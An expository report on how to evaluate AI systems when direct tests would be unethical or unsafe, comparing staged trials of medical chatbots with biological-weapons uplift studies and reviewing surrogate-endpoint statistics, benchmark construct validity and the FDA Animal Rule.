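# Evaluating AI when real-world tests are unethical or unsafe: patient care, biological weapons and the validation of proxies

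## Why some effects of AI cannot be tested directly

Evaluators can usually test the effects of an AI system directly. To learn whether a model writes working software, they ask it for a program and run it, and a crash during the test harms no one. Some effects cannot be tested this way because producing them even once could injure or kill people. Evaluators then rely on indirect evidence, such as exam questions, simulations, exercises on paper and laboratory work with harmless materials. They face this problem when they study whether a medical chatbot makes the patients who use it healthier, or whether a chatbot with a good command of biology makes a biological attack more likely.

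Evaluators may not release a chatbot and count the deaths to learn whether it harms patients or helps someone carry out a biological attack. Doctors can still study the effect on patients slowly and under rules, starting with arrangements in which the chatbot can do no harm and ending with a trial in live care. Biological attacks cannot be studied in this way because no stage of the research could include an attack, so evaluators will never be able to compare what they measure instead with the real outcome.

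### Terms

The target outcome is the real-world result an evaluator wants to know about, such as a patient's recovery or a successful attack. A proxy is what the evaluator measures instead, such as a chatbot's score on a medical licensing exam.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Suppose 20 of 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure with web search alone, and 30 of 100 finish it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. If nobody succeeds without the AI, H is zero and U is infinite, which they take as a sign that the system lets its users do something they could not do without it.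 The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it does not show the absolute size of the gain. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent both give U = 2.

Writers on AI use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use it. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) associates uplift studies with harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement from one model version to the next. Two published "uplift" figures may therefore measure very different things.

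To measure uplift, researchers need a control arm, the group that works without the AI system, such as novices who may search the web but may not use a chatbot. Keeping this group from using AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now have AI built in, and that members of the control arm can go home and ask a commercial chatbot. Participants in a drug trial seldom have such easy access to the experimental drug. Any such use of AI improves the control arm's results and makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

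Elicitation is what testers do to get the best performance from a model, for example by giving it web search or rewriting the question until it answers well. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle living material rather than work on a computer, such as a teaching room where students grow harmless bacteria.

### Patient care: testing in stages

A doctor owes each patient the best treatment she knows of, so it is not obvious how she can let chance decide which patients get a chatbot's advice and which get ordinary care. Freedman (1987) gives an influential answer in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*. Equipoise is uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. Ethicists had understood it as the individual investigator's state of mind, and the evidence had to be exactly balanced for her. Freedman objected that hardly any trial could meet this demand, because a hunch upsets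 the balance, and so does the first pair of results, which counts as much in the final statistics as the last pair.

He proposed that the uncertainty should lie in the expert community instead. Clinical equipoise, as he called it, exists when competent clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if the investigator prefers one. A trial is ethical if this disagreement exists at the start and the design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will settle it. The second condition rules out trials too small or badly designed to persuade anyone. Once the evidence favours one treatment so strongly that no open-minded clinician who knew it would still prefer the other, equipoise no longer exists. The trial is then no longer justified and should stop, even if it was scheduled to run longer. In many trials, a data-monitoring committee independent of the investigators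 reviews the interim results to see whether this has happened.

Freedman's argument about medical treatments also applies to chatbots. A hospital may run a trial of a chatbot if doctors disagree about whether patients do better with it, an ethics committee approves the trial and the patients consent. The hospital may not run the trial if the chatbot's advice is plainly worse than a nurse's.

The stages before the trial have to provide evidence that the disagreement is reasonable. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) models the stages of evaluation on the phases of drug development. In phase 0, developers study what clinicians need and measure the algorithm's accuracy on limited data. In phase 1, they tune it for a particular use, for example by deciding how many false alarms to accept for each missed case, and test the interface with people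 working through hypothetical patients. In phase 2, the intended users work with the tool in a medical setting, and researchers measure intermediate results, such as whether decisions come closer to treatment guidelines. Phase 3 is a large trial of health outcomes. Park and colleagues want it to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, because the tool's effect depends on how its users respond to it. Phase 4 is surveillance after release. Each phase exposes more people to some risk, but by then there is more reason to think the risk is small.

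Staged trials still miss some effects. A trial with two thousand patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in fifty thousand, and a one-year trial cannot show what happens in the tenth year. But researchers can in principle measure the target outcome. A researcher who doubts that a proxy predicts recovery can measure recovery directly, given enough money and time.

### Biological attack: no stage to reach

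The ethical rules that permit clinical trials cannot justify testing a biological attack, because the victims could not consent and there are no two treatments between which experts might be undecided. The law also bans the steps leading up to an attack. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of biological weapons, and according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the convention that supplemented it entered into force in 1975. Its Article I commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. An experimenter therefore cannot carry out the intermediate steps and stop before the release, even though those steps would make the most informative tests.

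Even a study that stops well short of making a weapon carries legal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that researchers who carry out or publish work on AI assistance with weapons might inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties. It also describes the problem of information hazards, which are knowledge whose spread does harm. A paper that showed exactly where a model helped would also show an attacker what to ask it about. Governments may know more, but much of the relevant data is classified.

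So researchers use what the same review calls benign proxy tasks, harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. These tasks need supervision too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, states that someone must watch the participants directly as they work, for both safety and the data.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking such proxies against other tasks that are similar but distinct. How far this can go depends partly on the statistical conditions for a good proxy, discussed next. The final inference, from harmless tasks to the weapon, must still rest on argument. Measuring laboratory skill also cannot establish whether a chatbot makes an attack more likely, because that depends on how many people would try, what materials they could get and whether anyone would catch them.

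### Two ways to be wrong

A proxy can mislead by making a harmful system look safe (false reassurance) or a safe system look harmful (false alarm).

A test that overstates an AI's ability leads to opposite errors in the two domains. In medicine it gives false reassurance, because patients will rely on a chatbot that is worse than its score. In biology it gives a false alarm, and the dangerous mistake is to understate ability. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, also affects the two kinds of test differently. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, treats most test scores as lower bounds, since a determined user with time may get more out of a model than a standard test run does. More elicitation corrects that underestimate. In medicine, more elicitation can make a test misleading, because a carefully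 worded question that contains every relevant symptom brings out an answer that a frightened patient who types half the story will not receive. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) says that medical tests of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, often leave unstated the assumption that patients will ask such questions. Another unstated assumption is that the model's answer is the final decision, when in practice the patient decides.

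The consequences of these errors also differ. In medicine both fall on patients: false reassurance exposes some of them to bad advice, and false alarm keeps a useful tool from others. Both harms are serious, but a later stage of testing can expose a false reassurance while few people are affected, and a trial can be stopped. With biological weapons, the first evidence that a reassurance was false might be an attack. SecureBio calls this a catastrophic asymmetry, and Vaccaro and colleagues agree that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than issuing a needless warning. Needless warnings still do harm, because some abilities that help with weapons also help with medical research, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so restrictions aimed at attackers hamper legitimate scientists too.

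Two sets of advice on study design conflict. The significance level is the chance of reporting an effect when none exists, and power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95 percent power at a significance level of 0.05 for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, so that missing a real effect is no more likely than reporting a false one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter, out of concern that findings may not replicate. A trial just large enough to meet the first standard would detect the same effect only about 79 percent of the time under the stricter threshold. To meet both, researchers need roughly half as many participants again. If they can't afford that, the first standard seems better for biological risk,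 because people can easily mistake a study too small to detect a danger for proof that there is none. How the consequences of error should affect actual decisions also depends on what the evidence looks like.

### The ladder of evidence

SecureBio sorts evidence on biological risk into four tiers. The lowest is theoretical arguments, which include reasoning from the failures of past attacks, interviews with experts and forecasts. These arguments drew researchers and funders into the field but do little to persuade sceptics. The second tier is tests of models, which range from multiple-choice exams to long simulated research tasks. The third is real-world uplift studies, in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI, and the fourth is incidents and near-misses. SecureBio leaves striking demonstrations, such as a single alarming transcript, out of the tiers because it sees them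 more as a way of presenting evidence than as a kind of evidence.

Evaluators do not go straight to the third tier because of its cost. SecureBio estimates that a set of test questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and far less to run on each new model, while an uplift study of adequate size costs millions and might be run once a year. The essay compares tests of models to the in vitro stage of drug discovery, when chemists try a compound on cells in a dish, which is better than reasoning about mechanism and much cheaper than a clinical trial. The comparison is fair about cost, but it makes the tests look easier to validate than they are. Drug developers learn how far to trust a laboratory assay because some of the compounds are later tried in patients, whereas the results of a biology test can be checked in a wet lab at most.

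Even a real attack may not reveal AI's effect, because investigators would have to show that the attack would not have happened without AI. One guess from SecureBio is that the first offenders will be people who were already nearly capable and got a little help from AI, which would make its contribution very hard to isolate.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six steps for clinical AI: development on past records, checks at other hospitals and in later periods, silent evaluation, early clinical studies, a randomized trial, and surveillance. In silent evaluation, the system runs on real patients' cases without influencing their care, and researchers compare its predictions with what happened. This practice is new, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals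 introduce and monitor such systems, finds that the methods for silent evaluation vary and are not yet standardised. The *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022), or DECIDE-AI, covers the next step. It recommends small studies in live care, before any large trial, to examine safety and how clinicians use the system.

Here are the two ladders side by side, with the addition of studies in which volunteers work on paper. Developers have run such studies for biological risk, but SecureBio's four tiers do not separate them out.

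| Kind of evidence | Biological risk | Clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Past attacks, expert opinion, forecasts | What clinicians need and why a tool might help |
| Model alone | Question sets and simulated research | Accuracy on past patient records |
| People on written scenarios | Volunteers draft plans with or without AI | Clinicians or patients work through invented cases |
| Real setting, harmless by design | Wet-lab work with safe substitutes | Silent evaluation on current patients |
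| Target outcome in a controlled study | Impossible | Small early studies, then a randomized trial |
| Target outcome outside any study | Attacks and near-misses | Surveillance after release |

The two studies in the fourth row match only loosely. In a wet-lab study, real people use the AI but the target outcome does not occur, while a silent evaluation records patients' real outcomes without anyone using the AI. The fifth row shows a permanent difference between the domains.

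This report first explains the statistical conditions for one measure to stand in for another, and how drug regulators have coped when they could not test effectiveness in humans. It then presents the evidence in the order of the table, so that at each step we can check whether the easier test before it predicted the result. The last topics are attempts to check easy tests against harder ones and decisions that cannot wait for a checked proxy, because both make sense only after the earlier evidence.

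## When one measure can stand in for another

Medical researchers often cannot wait for the outcome they care about. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, estimate that in one type of early breast cancer about 13 years pass before a fifth of patients have died, but only about six before a fifth have relapsed or died. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time. The quicker measure is called a surrogate endpoint, and since the 1980s statisticians have worked out when it is safe to rely on one. Their methods for checking a proxy are among the most developed in any field.

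It isn't enough to justify a proxy that the people who do well on it also tend to do well later, which can be shown with a little algebra.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, counted a proxy as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the target outcome. This definition reflects how researchers want to use surrogates, which is to conclude from the proxy result whether the treatment affects the target outcome.

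Let Z be the treatment (0 in the control arm, 1 in the treated arm), S the proxy and T the target outcome. Write f(T) for the distribution of the outcome among everyone in the trial, and f(T | Z) for its distribution within one arm. Prentice's definition is then:

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment leaves the proxy unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged. Researchers would need many trials to check this directly, so they check four conditions instead, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write as follows:

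- The treatment changes the proxy: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment changes the target outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The proxy predicts the target outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- Among people with the same proxy value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last condition, which we call the independence condition, is the most important. Suppose blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke in a comparison of two drugs. Two patients with the same blood pressure must then have the same risk of stroke, whichever drug they took. If one drug also damages blood vessels without changing blood pressure, the condition fails.

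To see why the condition matters, note that the outcome rate in each arm is an average of the rates at each level of the proxy, weighted by the share of people at that level:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S, Z) × f(S | Z), summed over the levels of S

Under the independence condition, the outcome rate at each level of the proxy is the same in both arms, so the overall rates can differ only if the arms have different shares of participants at each level. A treatment that doesn't change those shares therefore doesn't change the overall outcome rate. Changing the shares will change the outcome rate if the proxy predicts the outcome and the effects of the changes don't cancel out.

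Prentice's own example, breast cancer screening, shows how hard the condition is to meet. He considered using a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a proxy for death. Screening must then make no difference to the risk of death among women without the diagnosis, so "advanced" has to be defined broadly enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. It must also make no difference among women with the diagnosis, so the definition has to be narrow enough that earlier detection no longer helps anyone it covers. A definition that meets one of these requirements tends to fail the other.

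Under the definition, whether a measure is a good surrogate also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice wrote that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs but useless in a trial of cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates. In a large prevention trial, the treated group had improved its blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol relative to the control group, but the expected difference in heart disease had not appeared.

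Statisticians found two further problems with Prentice's criteria. If a trial has already shown that the treatment changes the target outcome, the proxy is no longer needed. And a trial cannot prove the independence condition, because failing to detect a difference between the arms does not show that there is none. One attempted fix was to calculate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the proxy explains, which should be close to 100 percent. When Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues tried this on two ovarian cancer trials, they got 134 percent, which is impossible for a true proportion. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

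### The surrogate paradox

In a hypothetical trial, patients with a chronic illness get either usual care or usual care plus a chatbot. The proxy is a quiz on how to manage the illness, and the target outcome is admission to hospital.

| | Usual care | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score high on the quiz | 50% | 80% |
| Admissions among high scorers | 10% | 15% |
| Admissions among low scorers | 20% | 25% |
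| Admissions overall | 15% | 17% |

The overall hospitalization rates are weighted averages: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 percent with usual care, and 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 17 percent with the chatbot. Within each arm, high scorers go to hospital less often than low scorers. The chatbot raises the share of high scorers from 50 to 80 percent, but it also raises the share of patients who go to hospital.

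The treatment changes the proxy, the treatment changes the outcome, and the proxy predicts the outcome, so three of Prentice's conditions hold. The independence condition fails, because high scorers have a 10 percent risk of admission without the chatbot and a 15 percent risk with it. If it had held, admissions with the chatbot would have been 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 percent, three points lower than without it. A researcher with only the quiz results would expect this improvement. But the chatbot also does five points of harm by some route that the quiz doesn't measure, perhaps by reassuring patients who ought to call a doctor, so admissions rise by two points overall.

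A treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that the standard ways of testing a proxy cannot fully rule out the paradox.

Small trials make the problem worse. By the usual formula, with 80 percent power at a significance level of 0.05, researchers would need about 36 patients per arm to detect the improvement in quiz scores, but about 5,300 per arm to detect the rise in admissions. A trial large enough to detect the improvement could therefore be far too small to detect the harm. Baker and Kramer (2012), in *Surrogate Endpoint Analysis*, warn that small trials of this kind are highly sensitive to departures from the independence condition. In the invented trial, three points of hidden harm would have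 been enough to cancel the whole benefit.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best-known real case concerns heart attack survivors, many of whom have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die of heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppress the extra beats.

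The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saves lives. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first took the drugs without blinding so that the investigators could find those who responded. The investigators then randomly assigned only the responders to a drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore already improved in every patient who took a drug in the main trial.

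The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part too in 1991 because of excess deaths.

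Deaths more than doubled. They should have fallen if fewer extra beats meant a lower risk of death regardless of how the reduction came about, so the drugs must have affected survival by another route, which the investigators could not identify. Tracking milder events would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, new nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal heart failure were equally common in both groups.

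Whether a proxy succeeds or fails depends on the patients and treatments. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### Patients and trials

An individual-level association exists when people who score better on the proxy also tend to have better outcomes. A trial-level association exists when, across trials, an intervention's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers can look for an individual-level association in any group of patients, but they need several randomized trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome to look for a trial-level one.

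A measure can predict how individual patients fare without predicting how well a treatment works. When breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no remaining tumour, which doctors call a pathological complete response. The 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues describes an analysis of 12 trials of such treatment with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse or death of those without one (a ratio of 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably lead to fewer relapses and deaths. The treatments' effects on complete response accounted for only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death (a trial-level R-squared of 0.03).

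Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this happens. A treatment can affect survival directly, as the heart-rhythm drugs did. A hidden factor can also drive both the proxy and survival. For example, patients with a less aggressive cancer respond better and live longer, whatever treatment they get. The third reason, which they consider the most important, is that doctors react to the proxy. If a tumour remains after the first drug, the doctor prescribes stronger treatment after surgery. This narrows the gap in survival between a drug with many complete responses and one with few, even if a complete response prolongs life.

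The same review found that survival without relapse predicted overall survival for one class of drugs given after breast surgery. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level R-squared was 0.85 and the individual-level correlation was 0.90. Individual-level results were strong in both cases, so a researcher who had seen only those results could not have guessed that one proxy would work and the other would fail.

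### Estimating the link across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues set out the standard way to measure both associations. In the first stage, researchers estimate two effects in each trial i, one on the proxy and one on the target outcome, for each patient j:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

Here μ_Si and μ_Ti are the control-arm averages, α_i is the treatment's effect on the proxy, β_i is its effect on the outcome, and the ε terms are the differences between individual patients. The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between a patient's two ε terms after the model has removed the effects of trial and treatment.

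In the second stage, each trial becomes a single point with coordinates α_i and β_i, and researchers fit a line through the points:

β_i = γ₀ + γ₁ α_i + error

If the trial-level R-squared is 1, every point lies on the regression line, and the effect on the proxy in a new trial gives the effect on the outcome exactly. If it is near 0, the effect on the proxy can't be used to predict the effect on the outcome.

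Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* gives a line for predicting a drug's effect on survival in advanced colorectal cancer from its effect on a proxy, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. The line is ln(ratio for death) = 0.012 + 0.823 × ln(ratio for progression), where each ratio is the event rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the control treatment. If a new drug cuts the rate of progression by 30 percent, the line predicts that it will cut the death rate by about 25 percent.

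Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues tried the method on ovarian cancer, with time to progression as the proxy for survival. The trial-level R-squared was 0.94 and the individual-level one was 0.89, so they accepted the proxy. They also tried it on an eye disease that gradually destroys vision, with eyesight at six months as the proxy for eyesight at one year. Although this was the same measurement on the same patients, taken six months earlier, the trial-level R-squared was only 0.69 and the individual-level one 0.48, too low to rely on.

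The method needs a lot of data. In simulations with ten small trials whose effects differed little, the fullest version of the model could be fitted only 44 percent of the time, against 98 percent with fifty trials. Effects also have to vary between trials, because a slope can't be estimated from identical points. Each point is an estimate, and Burzykowski shows that when the target outcome is rare, the errors in these estimates can hide the real differences between trials. Because researchers measure both effects on the same patients, the errors also tend to move together, which can produce a correlation that has nothing to do with the treatments.

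Germany's institute for assessing health care judges a proxy by the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation R, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. If the whole interval lies at or above 0.85, the proxy is highly reliable. If the whole interval lies at or below 0.70, it is invalid, and anything else is uncertain. This standard is so demanding that even the successful breast cancer proxy would count as uncertain, because its R-squared of 0.85 had an interval that began at 0.67, which corresponds to an R of 0.82. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe an alternative called the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the proxy from which researchers may conclude that the treatment also affects the outcome.

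A high R-squared can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, it was 0.98 across ten trials from a time when patients had few treatment options after their tumours grew. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of effective treatments available after progression.

### Relying on a proxy in a new trial

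Past trials can establish a link, but the researcher wants to use it for a treatment that nobody has yet tested on the target outcome. Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, proposes five conditions for doing so:

1. The sample-size multiplier is acceptable. This is the number of patients a trial needs if it predicts the outcome from the proxy, divided by the number it needs if it measures the outcome. With a multiplier of 1.6, a trial that would have needed 1,000 patients needs 1,600.
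2. The prediction separation score is above 1. To get the score, researchers take the range of predicted effects across the past trials and divide it by the width of the prediction band in the middle of that range. Above 1, the best and worst proxy results lead to predictions that do not overlap.
3. The new treatment works by a mechanism similar to that of the treatments in the past trials.
4. After researchers have measured the proxy, patients receive further treatment similar to what patients received in the past trials.
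5. The treatment is unlikely to cause serious harm after researchers have measured the proxy.

Only the sample-size multiplier and the separation score are calculated. The other conditions are judgements about biology and medical practice that no amount of past data can settle. The last condition is especially hard to judge, because a trial that ends once researchers have measured the proxy ends before late harms appear. In AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, an account of a workshop on cancer trials, Nicole Gormley of the FDA similarly said that even a validated surrogate may be wrong for a trial with different patients or a drug with a different mechanism.

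Many of the surrogates that regulators accept have much less support than this. Wallach and colleagues examined 37 that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, they found no published meta-analysis of trials that linked the surrogate to any clinical outcome (Craven, 2024, *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*). For the other 15, they found 59 pairs of surrogate and outcome with a reported R-squared, and the evidence was strong for 10 pairs. In cancer, *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* reviewed 15 analyses that the FDA published between 2005 and 2022, and only one found a strong correlation between a surrogate and survival. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviewed 12 surrogates in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival after treatment for earlier-stage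 cancer had consistently good support, with a median R-squared of 0.92, compared with 0.33 for tumour shrinkage in advanced cancer.

A surrogate can be good even if there is no meta-analysis to support it. Joseph Ross, the senior author of the study of chronic diseases, told Craven that some are strong, such as a breathing test for chronic lung disease. The FDA says it also considers evidence about how a disease works and its own unpublished analyses. But outsiders cannot check this, because the agency's public table lists more than 200 surrogates without rating the evidence for them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*. The memo cites the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain, although the agency's own statisticians had found no association between changes in the protein and how patients fared.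 In October 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said the agency would compare surrogates with clinical outcomes in its past accelerated approvals, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments in his own words* (2025).

### Construct validity

All of these methods require at least a few trials that measured the target outcome. Psychologists who test personality or intelligence have no such trials, because they cannot observe these traits directly and compare them with the test scores. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the intended construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and applies it to language models, whose "reasoning" cannot be observed directly either.

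Psychologists gather several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets these out for tests of language models. For example, a set of written questions meant to measure a model's skill at solving laboratory problems has face validity if it looks like a test of that skill, and content validity if it covers every important part of the skill, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. It has convergent validity if models that do well on it also do well on other tests of laboratory skill, and discriminant validity if its scores do not track unrelated tests as closely. If its scores track a test of general knowledge equally well, the questions probably measure general knowledge. The set has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside standard, such as success in actual laboratory work.

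This evidence is weaker than a trial-level association. Scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions may correlate because they all depend on skill at multiple choice. Even a perfect measure of a model's knowledge would not show how much people gain from using the model. Raman and colleagues argue that in health care, even a well-designed benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) leaves gaps between test and use that only real outcome data can close.

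Most AI tests lack even this weaker evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, in a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none. The developers of slightly under half offered no evidence or argument that the test was valid. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds that developers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world results that people assume they predict.

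### What evaluators of AI would need

To apply the trial-level method to a medical chatbot, researchers would run a randomized trial of each model, as if it were a new drug, measure the model's effects on a proxy and on patients' health, and plot one point per model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this approach to tests of language models in general.

Some common AI proxies do not fit the method neatly. In a drug trial, each patient has a blood pressure reading, so researchers can check whether patients with better readings live longer. When a chatbot takes a medical exam by itself, no patient has a score, so researchers cannot look for an individual-level association. All the evidence that the exam is a good proxy has to come from comparing models.

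That comparison needs a good number of models. With only two, a line passes through both points and R-squared is 1 whatever the true relationship is. The models must also differ in quality. If hospitals run trials only of the best chatbots, and those all score between 95 and 98 percent on the exam, the estimated slope will be unreliable. A useful set would include some mediocre systems, but the equipoise rule limits how poorly they can perform.

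Evaluators also need a reason to expect the link to hold for the next model, which may be the harder requirement. Developers replace models faster than researchers can finish patient trials, so a hospital will usually want to use a model that no trial has covered. Baker's condition about similar mechanisms applies here. A new model with the same exam score might make rarer but more convincing mistakes, and patients might follow its advice more readily. Either change could break the link without changing the score. Evidence that the new model has similar errors, a similar interface and similar users to the models already tested would help. The surroundings also matter, as they did in colorectal cancer. If doctors stop double-checking the chatbot's advice, an R-squared calculated when they still checked it no longer applies.

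For biological weapons, nobody can measure β_i, but researchers can still use the method to check whether a model's score on written questions predicts a closer proxy, how much the model helps novices in a wet lab. Drug regulators have also lacked β_i for treatments that could not ethically be tested for effectiveness in people, and they accepted animal studies in place of human trials.

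## A legal precedent: approving drugs without human efficacy trials

Nobody can run an ordinary trial of a smallpox drug, because vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980 and no ethics committee would let researchers infect volunteers with it. Treatments for anthrax, plague, nerve agents and high doses of radiation are similarly hard to test. Governments still want to stock such drugs in case of an attack, so the FDA had to decide what evidence of efficacy (that a drug works) it would accept in place of human trials. In 1999 it proposed a regulation that drug developers call the Animal Rule, and it adopted the rule on 31 May 2002.

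Under the rule, the FDA can approve a drug based on well-controlled animal studies if they establish that the drug is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans". According to FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*, this route is only for drugs that address serious or life-threatening conditions caused by exposure to a lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substance. Exposing volunteers to the substance must also be unethical, field trials after an accident or attack must have been infeasible, and there must be no other route to approval.

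### The conditions

McDermott (2025), in *U.S. FDA Regulatory Framework*, a talk to European regulators, stresses that a product must meet all four of the rule's conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance harms the body and how the drug prevents or reduces that harm.
2. The drug works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one. A single species is enough if researchers know it well enough as a model of the human response.
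3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want from the drug, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
4. Data on how animals and people absorb the drug and respond to it allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

The animals' survival is a proxy for the patients' survival, and the conditions stand in for the trial-level association that nobody can measure. The dose condition is needed because species absorb and clear drugs at different rates, so a dose that saves a monkey may do nothing for a person. Researchers therefore measure the drug's concentration in the blood of animals that survive, then look for a dose that gives healthy volunteers at least the same concentration.

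The company must still show that the drug is safe in humans, by the same standards as for any other drug. It can test safety in healthy volunteers, so only the evidence of efficacy comes from animals.

Approval comes with three further conditions. The company must study the drug in patients once that becomes feasible and ethical, and must include a plan for doing so in its application. The FDA can restrict how doctors use the drug if needed for safety. Patients must receive a leaflet, before they take the drug if possible, explaining that its efficacy was studied only in animals.

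The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals* lists 18 products, the latest approved in October 2024. They treat or prevent anthrax, plague, smallpox, botulism, radiation sickness and poisoning by cyanide or the nerve agent soman. At least eight were already on the market for other uses. Levofloxacin, for example, was an established antibiotic when the FDA approved it for plague in April 2012, so animal studies were needed only to show that it worked against one more infection. Raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax, was a new drug when the FDA approved it that December.

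### Tecovirimat

Tecovirimat, which the FDA approved for smallpox in July 2018, shows how the conditions work in practice. The drug blocks a protein that viruses of the smallpox family need to spread through the body. In the main efficacy studies, researchers infected monkeys with the mpox virus (formerly called monkeypox) and rabbits with rabbitpox, both relatives of smallpox. One of the 20 monkeys on placebo survived, compared with about 95 percent of those given an adequate dose. All the rabbits on placebo died. Researchers then gave the drug or a placebo to 449 healthy adults. The dose they chose produced about twice the average blood concentration found in the protected monkeys, with no worrying side effects.

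The evidence on smallpox in humans was therefore indirect, since both the species and the virus were different. A field study could have tested the drug directly, but there were no smallpox patients. When the FDA approved an injectable form of tecovirimat in 2022, it required the manufacturer, SIGA Technologies, to plan a field study in case smallpox returns. The study should compare tecovirimat with another antiviral, brincidofovir, and with the two combined.

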